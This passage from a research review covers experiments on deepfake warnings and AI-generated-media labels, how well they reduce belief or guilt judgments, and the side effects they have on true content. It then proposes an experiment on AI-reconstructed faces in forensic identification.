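| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
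| Ordinary video | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary video | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Ordinary video | Specific, and therefore wrong | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect.

The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, even though it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the ordinary video, from 2.18 to 1.49. Some of a warning's benefit therefore seems to come from general caution, which also reduces belief in real recordings.

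In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer apologises for having eaten a burger. People who had read the specific warning still gave her an average guilt rating of 1.04, about halfway between "impossible to say" and the 2.00 given by people who saw an ordinary video with no warning. This time most people didn't believe a false warning on the ordinary video, and the average rating with that warning, 1.59, was not significantly lower than 2.00.

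Some participants who read a correct warning may have doubted it, which would explain part of its failure. But Clark and Lewandowsky found that the video also influenced people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake.

### Why believing the warning may not be enough

Psychologists have long known that false information can keep affecting people's reasoning after a clear correction. They call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction leaves a gap in it. If nothing else fills the gap, they keep using the discredited information.

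Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, suggest that this happened in their two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run in which nobody had identified the driver. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who claimed to have recognised a local politician at the wheel. Some of them first saw a warning, on its own, for at least five seconds. It explained what a deepfake is and said that somebody had flagged the video as one, so "the content is likely to be false".

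The warning had a larger effect on how fake people thought the video was than on how guilty they thought the politician was. It accounted for about 27% of the variation in perceived fakeness and 13% of the variation in perceived guilt in the first experiment, and 18% and 6% in the second. In both experiments, people who had read the warning still thought the politician was guiltier than did people who had seen no video.

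In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even the warning and the fraud convictions together only halved the video's effect on guilt ratings.

If the mental-model explanation is right, a warning should work better when it comes with another account of what happened, such as evidence that points to a different driver. Spearing and colleagues didn't test this.

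Some continued influence is also reasonable, because their warning said only that the content was *likely* to be false. If a participant thinks there is a 20% chance that the flag is wrong, and that a real witness would be right nine times in ten, the chance that the politician was the driver is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, much higher than for a politician nobody has accused. An 18% chance justifies some suspicion, but it doesn't justify leaning towards guilt, as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did on average even after a warning that stated outright that the video was fake.

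Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task could partly explain their results. Carter doesn't exist, and the video was nearly all that participants knew about him. When asked whether he was guilty, some may have answered within the story, as a filmgoer would say that a character did it. This objection is weaker for Spearing and colleagues' study, because their briefing gave participants more information and their questionnaire included unrelated questions, but their politician was also fictional.

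A deepfake may harm someone's reputation whether or not viewers believe it. In an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, viewers rated deepfakes of politicians as far less believable than genuine reports, but the deepfakes still hurt the politicians' reputations, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

### Labels that reduced belief

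*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of labels. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had already called misleading. Some saw a label in a small banner under the image. All participants first said how likely they were to share the post, then did an unrelated task, and finally rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

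Every label reduced belief, but by different amounts depending on its wording. In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one saying that the image was "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. If belief follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.14 moves a typical viewer from the 50th to the 44th percentile of people who saw no label, and one of 0.34 moves them to the 37th.

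The plain AI label had almost no effect on willingness to share, lowering it by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Neither result was clearly different from zero. People share posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as humour. Participants also reported only what they would do, and their real behaviour may differ.

Some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first. They were looking at a single post in a survey, so people scrolling through a feed would probably miss it more often.

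### Side effects on other posts

Since all of Wittenberg and colleagues' images were misleading, a label that made people distrust everything would have done well in their experiments. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, avoided this problem by mixing true and false claims. Their 1,354 participants, from the EU and the United States, each judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI image or a human-made one, such as a photograph. Different groups saw no labels, correct labels or labels that were sometimes wrong.

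Labelling the AI images raised the share of false claims that participants rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims with AI images, and were more likely to accept false claims with human-made images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

To see whether labels helped overall, the team calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones:

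sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person who leans towards neither answer, that is the difference between about 59% and 58% correct. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it doesn't support the hope that labels make people think harder about what is true.

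About 76% of participants still wanted the labels on real platforms. They weren't especially trusting, though, since 67% of those who saw only correct labels thought some AI images had gone unlabelled. The labels had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their answers. This matters for reconstructions because the main purpose of disclosure there is to reduce unjustified confidence.

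The task may have made the labels look less useful than they are. The team asked people to identify false claims and told the unlabelled group that some images might come from AI, so everyone was already on guard. Casual readers might gain more from a label, but they might also spend less time thinking about what it means.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on a news article instead of a social media post. Their random sample of 3,861 British adults makes the results easier to generalise than those from volunteers on survey websites. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For about half of them, the article ended with an icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

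The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It didn't change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation online. Rated accuracy fell less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The published figures imply a drop of about 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for everyone else, so unfamiliarity with the technology may account for much of the overall drop.

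### What a label does while people look at a face

Ratings show what people conclude after seeing a label, but not whether the label changed how they looked at the picture. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half of them AI-generated. Each face appeared for four seconds with no label or with a label, sometimes wrong, that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human".

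Labels made no clear difference to how quickly people first looked at a face. When an AI face had a label, people's eyes stopped at about 4% more places, and each stop was about 5% shorter. Total viewing time stayed about the same. People may have been looking back at the face to check it against the label, but some of the extra stops may have been on the label itself, which sat in a corner of the image.

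The brain recordings are harder to interpret. An electrical response 0.2 to 0.35 seconds after the face appeared was slightly stronger when there was a label, and a later one, at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, was slightly stronger when the label was wrong. In both cases the range of plausible effects included zero. People also had to move their eyes to the corner to read the label, which left very little time for its words to affect the earlier response. That response may just be a reaction to the extra white box on the screen.

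Mitrevska and colleagues had also run an online test to find AI faces that people reliably recognised as artificial, and only 82 of 320 passed. If the faces in the main experiment looked artificial, people could notice that "Made by a human" was wrong. They would have no such clue with a convincing reconstruction. The study provides evidence that people process a label while they look at a face, but not about whether the label improves their judgement, because it didn't test whether labels changed trust in the faces.

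### Why the results differ

On a common scale, the warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's study had a larger effect than the labels in Wittenberg and colleagues' study, even though the first study seems to show that warnings fail and the second that labels work. The table shows how much each disclosure reduced belief or judgments of guilt compared with the same material without it. Figures marked "about" are converted from other published statistics.

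| Study | Material | Disclosure | Reduction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Deepfake confession | Specific warning before the video | about 1.0 |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | Deepfake accusation | Warning shown alone for at least five seconds | about 0.8 |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Deepfake accusation with a voiceover | The same warning | about 0.5 |
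| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | Misleading AI image | Small banner: made with AI, could mislead | 0.34 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Misleading AI image | Small banner: made with AI | 0.14 |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | False claim with an AI image | "AI-Generated" in a corner | about 0.1 |

The studies reached opposite conclusions because they made different comparisons. Wittenberg and colleagues compared people who saw a label with people who saw the same post without one, and counted any reduction in belief as success. Clark and Lewandowsky compared people who had read a warning with people who never heard the confession, so a warning would have succeeded only if it removed the video's influence completely, and one that reduced it by more than half could still fail.

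The prominence of the warnings probably explains much of the difference in size. Viewers can hardly miss a warning that fills the screen before a video starts, but they can overlook a banner or corner label while looking at the picture. The deepfakes also had more influence for a warning to reduce, because participants knew almost nothing else about the case. The posts in the other two studies made claims about real people and events that many participants would have doubted even without a warning.

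The wording of a label matters because people infer more from it than it states. When a label describes how an image was made, people believe the accompanying claim less, even though the label doesn't directly address whether the claim is true. They believe it even less when the label adds that the image could mislead.

The right response also depends on the material. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages doesn't stop people* from believing them describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label naming the author of a message, yet the label didn't make the message less persuasive. That may be perfectly sensible, since an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it. A confession is different, because it is evidence only if the person actually made it. (With sexual deepfakes, much of the harm doesn't depend on belief, so a label does little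 about it.)

### A reconstruction is partly true

Nearly all of these experiments used wholly synthetic images, videos or text. A viewer is right to ignore a fake confession, but a viewer who completely ignores a reconstruction discards real evidence. In the Auckland photograph, the people and the stolen bass were real, but the logo was invented. Someone who missed a label would have trusted the logo, while someone who took the label to mean the whole photograph was fake might have doubted that the police had found a bass.

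Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people less willing to believe true claims shown with AI images. More precise wording might reduce this effect, but the evidence isn't encouraging. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, labeling an image "edited or digitally altered" lowered its credibility by 0.24 standard deviations, and labeling it as AI-generated lowered it by 0.23. People seem to have treated the two labels much alike, although they might distinguish them better if some of the images really were edited photographs.

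*Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) started from existing images and measured what people remembered. People who saw AI-edited versions reported an average of 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 for those who saw the unedited images again. The average rose to 4.6 when AI had also turned the edited images into videos. People were also more confident in their false memories.

That experiment compared edited images with unedited ones and didn't test the effect of labels, so it doesn't show whether a warning would have protected anyone's memory. But it suggests a problem that ratings taken a few minutes after a label can't detect. A witness who studies a sharpened face may later remember its invented nose as the one they saw in the street, even if they knew at the time that AI had drawn it. Police could reduce this risk by taking the witness's description before showing any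 reconstruction.

### What nobody seems to have tested

People don't necessarily recognise a sharpened face more often than a blurred one. The forensic software company Amped Software describes an experiment in *Does deep learning based super resolution help humans with face recognition* (2022). Its researchers enlarged very small pictures of 30 celebrities with two AI programs and with bicubic interpolation, then asked more than 130 people to name the celebrities. The AI versions looked better, but overall they didn't make people considerably more accurate.

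Celebrities are a special case because most viewers already know their faces. Police officers and jurors usually have to compare two pictures of a stranger, which is harder. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people, including those who do it for a living, commonly get 10% to 20% of such comparisons wrong even in ideal conditions. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tests how much worse people do when one of the pictures is very small, but it does not test AI-sharpened pictures.

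There also appears to be no published experiment in which mock jurors see AI-enhanced footage with and without disclosure. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked 136 people to tell authentic legal evidence from synthetic images, but the synthetic images were made from scratch, so it did not test how people weigh a picture that is partly real. The legal news site Above the Law writes that there is "precious little study" of how altering or enhancing video affects decisions in court. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) has called for training for judges and jurors, but that training would therefore have few experiments to draw on.

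The studies of labels tested words and icons, so they also leave open how people respond to an uncertainty map or to several candidate faces. Several faces might reduce overconfidence, but they could also cause more false matches. Suppose each reconstruction has a 10% chance of looking convincingly like a particular innocent suspect. With four independent reconstructions, the chance that at least one of them does is

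1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A viewer who looks for a resemblance to the suspect in any of the four faces would then be more likely to accuse the suspect than a viewer who saw only one face.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test could use the same task as *Peepers & Pixels*, in which people see a clear photograph and a small, poor one and decide whether both show the same person. That experiment varies the distance between the eyes in the poor picture from 30 pixels down to 5. The new one would add reconstructions made from the poor picture and assign people at random to five groups:

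1. The blurred picture alone.
2. One reconstruction, without disclosure.
3. One reconstruction, with the statement "AI drew this face from an image 16 pixels wide. Other faces fit equally well" (adjusted to the actual width).
4. Four different reconstructions, without disclosure.
5. Four different reconstructions, with the same statement.

Half the pairs would show the same person and half would show two people who look alike. The program should make many reconstructions of each blurred picture, and each participant should see one chosen at random. Otherwise the result could depend on whether one reconstruction happened to look like the right person.

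Researchers would need to count false matches and missed matches separately, because a label that makes people answer "different" more often will reduce false matches and increase missed ones, which could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Both errors have occurred in real cases. People wrongly named the gun-shop owner in Missouri as the agent, and the mugshot of the man arrested in Utah didn't match the sharpened portrait.

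Participants would also state their confidence in each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Suppose people who see one reconstruction without disclosure are right 60% of the time but are 85% confident on average. Disclosure works if it lowers their confidence to about 60% without changing their accuracy. But if their accuracy falls to 52%, disclosure has made them discard information that the reconstruction preserved. The group that sees only the blurred picture is needed to show whether a reconstruction with disclosure is any better than no reconstruction.

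The same experiment could measure all four outcomes. After the last pair, researchers would ask whether participants had noticed the statement and whether they believed it. The answers about each pair would show how participants judged the faces. To measure action, researchers could let participants choose whether to report each match, paying them 10 pence for a correct report and deducting 20 pence for a false one. At those rates, reporting makes money on average only if more than two thirds of the reports are correct, so a person who reports every match at 60% accuracy is acting with more confidence than the pictures justify.

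Such a study would be feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,470 judgements per group if the judgements are independent. If each person judges 20 pairs and each person's answers are slightly correlated (0.05), that comes to about 145 people per group, or 725 across five groups. Testing whether disclosure helps more with four faces than with one would take about twice as many people per group, because researchers would be comparing two differences.

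A follow-up study could show the blurred original next to the reconstruction. If Spearing and colleagues are right that people cling to discredited information when nothing replaces it, the original should make disclosure more effective by giving viewers something genuine to rely on. Another study could show mock jurors a short video in which it is unclear whether a man is holding a phone or a gun. They would see either the original or an enhanced version in which the object looks like a gun, with or without a warning that the software may have invented its outline, and then give a verdict.
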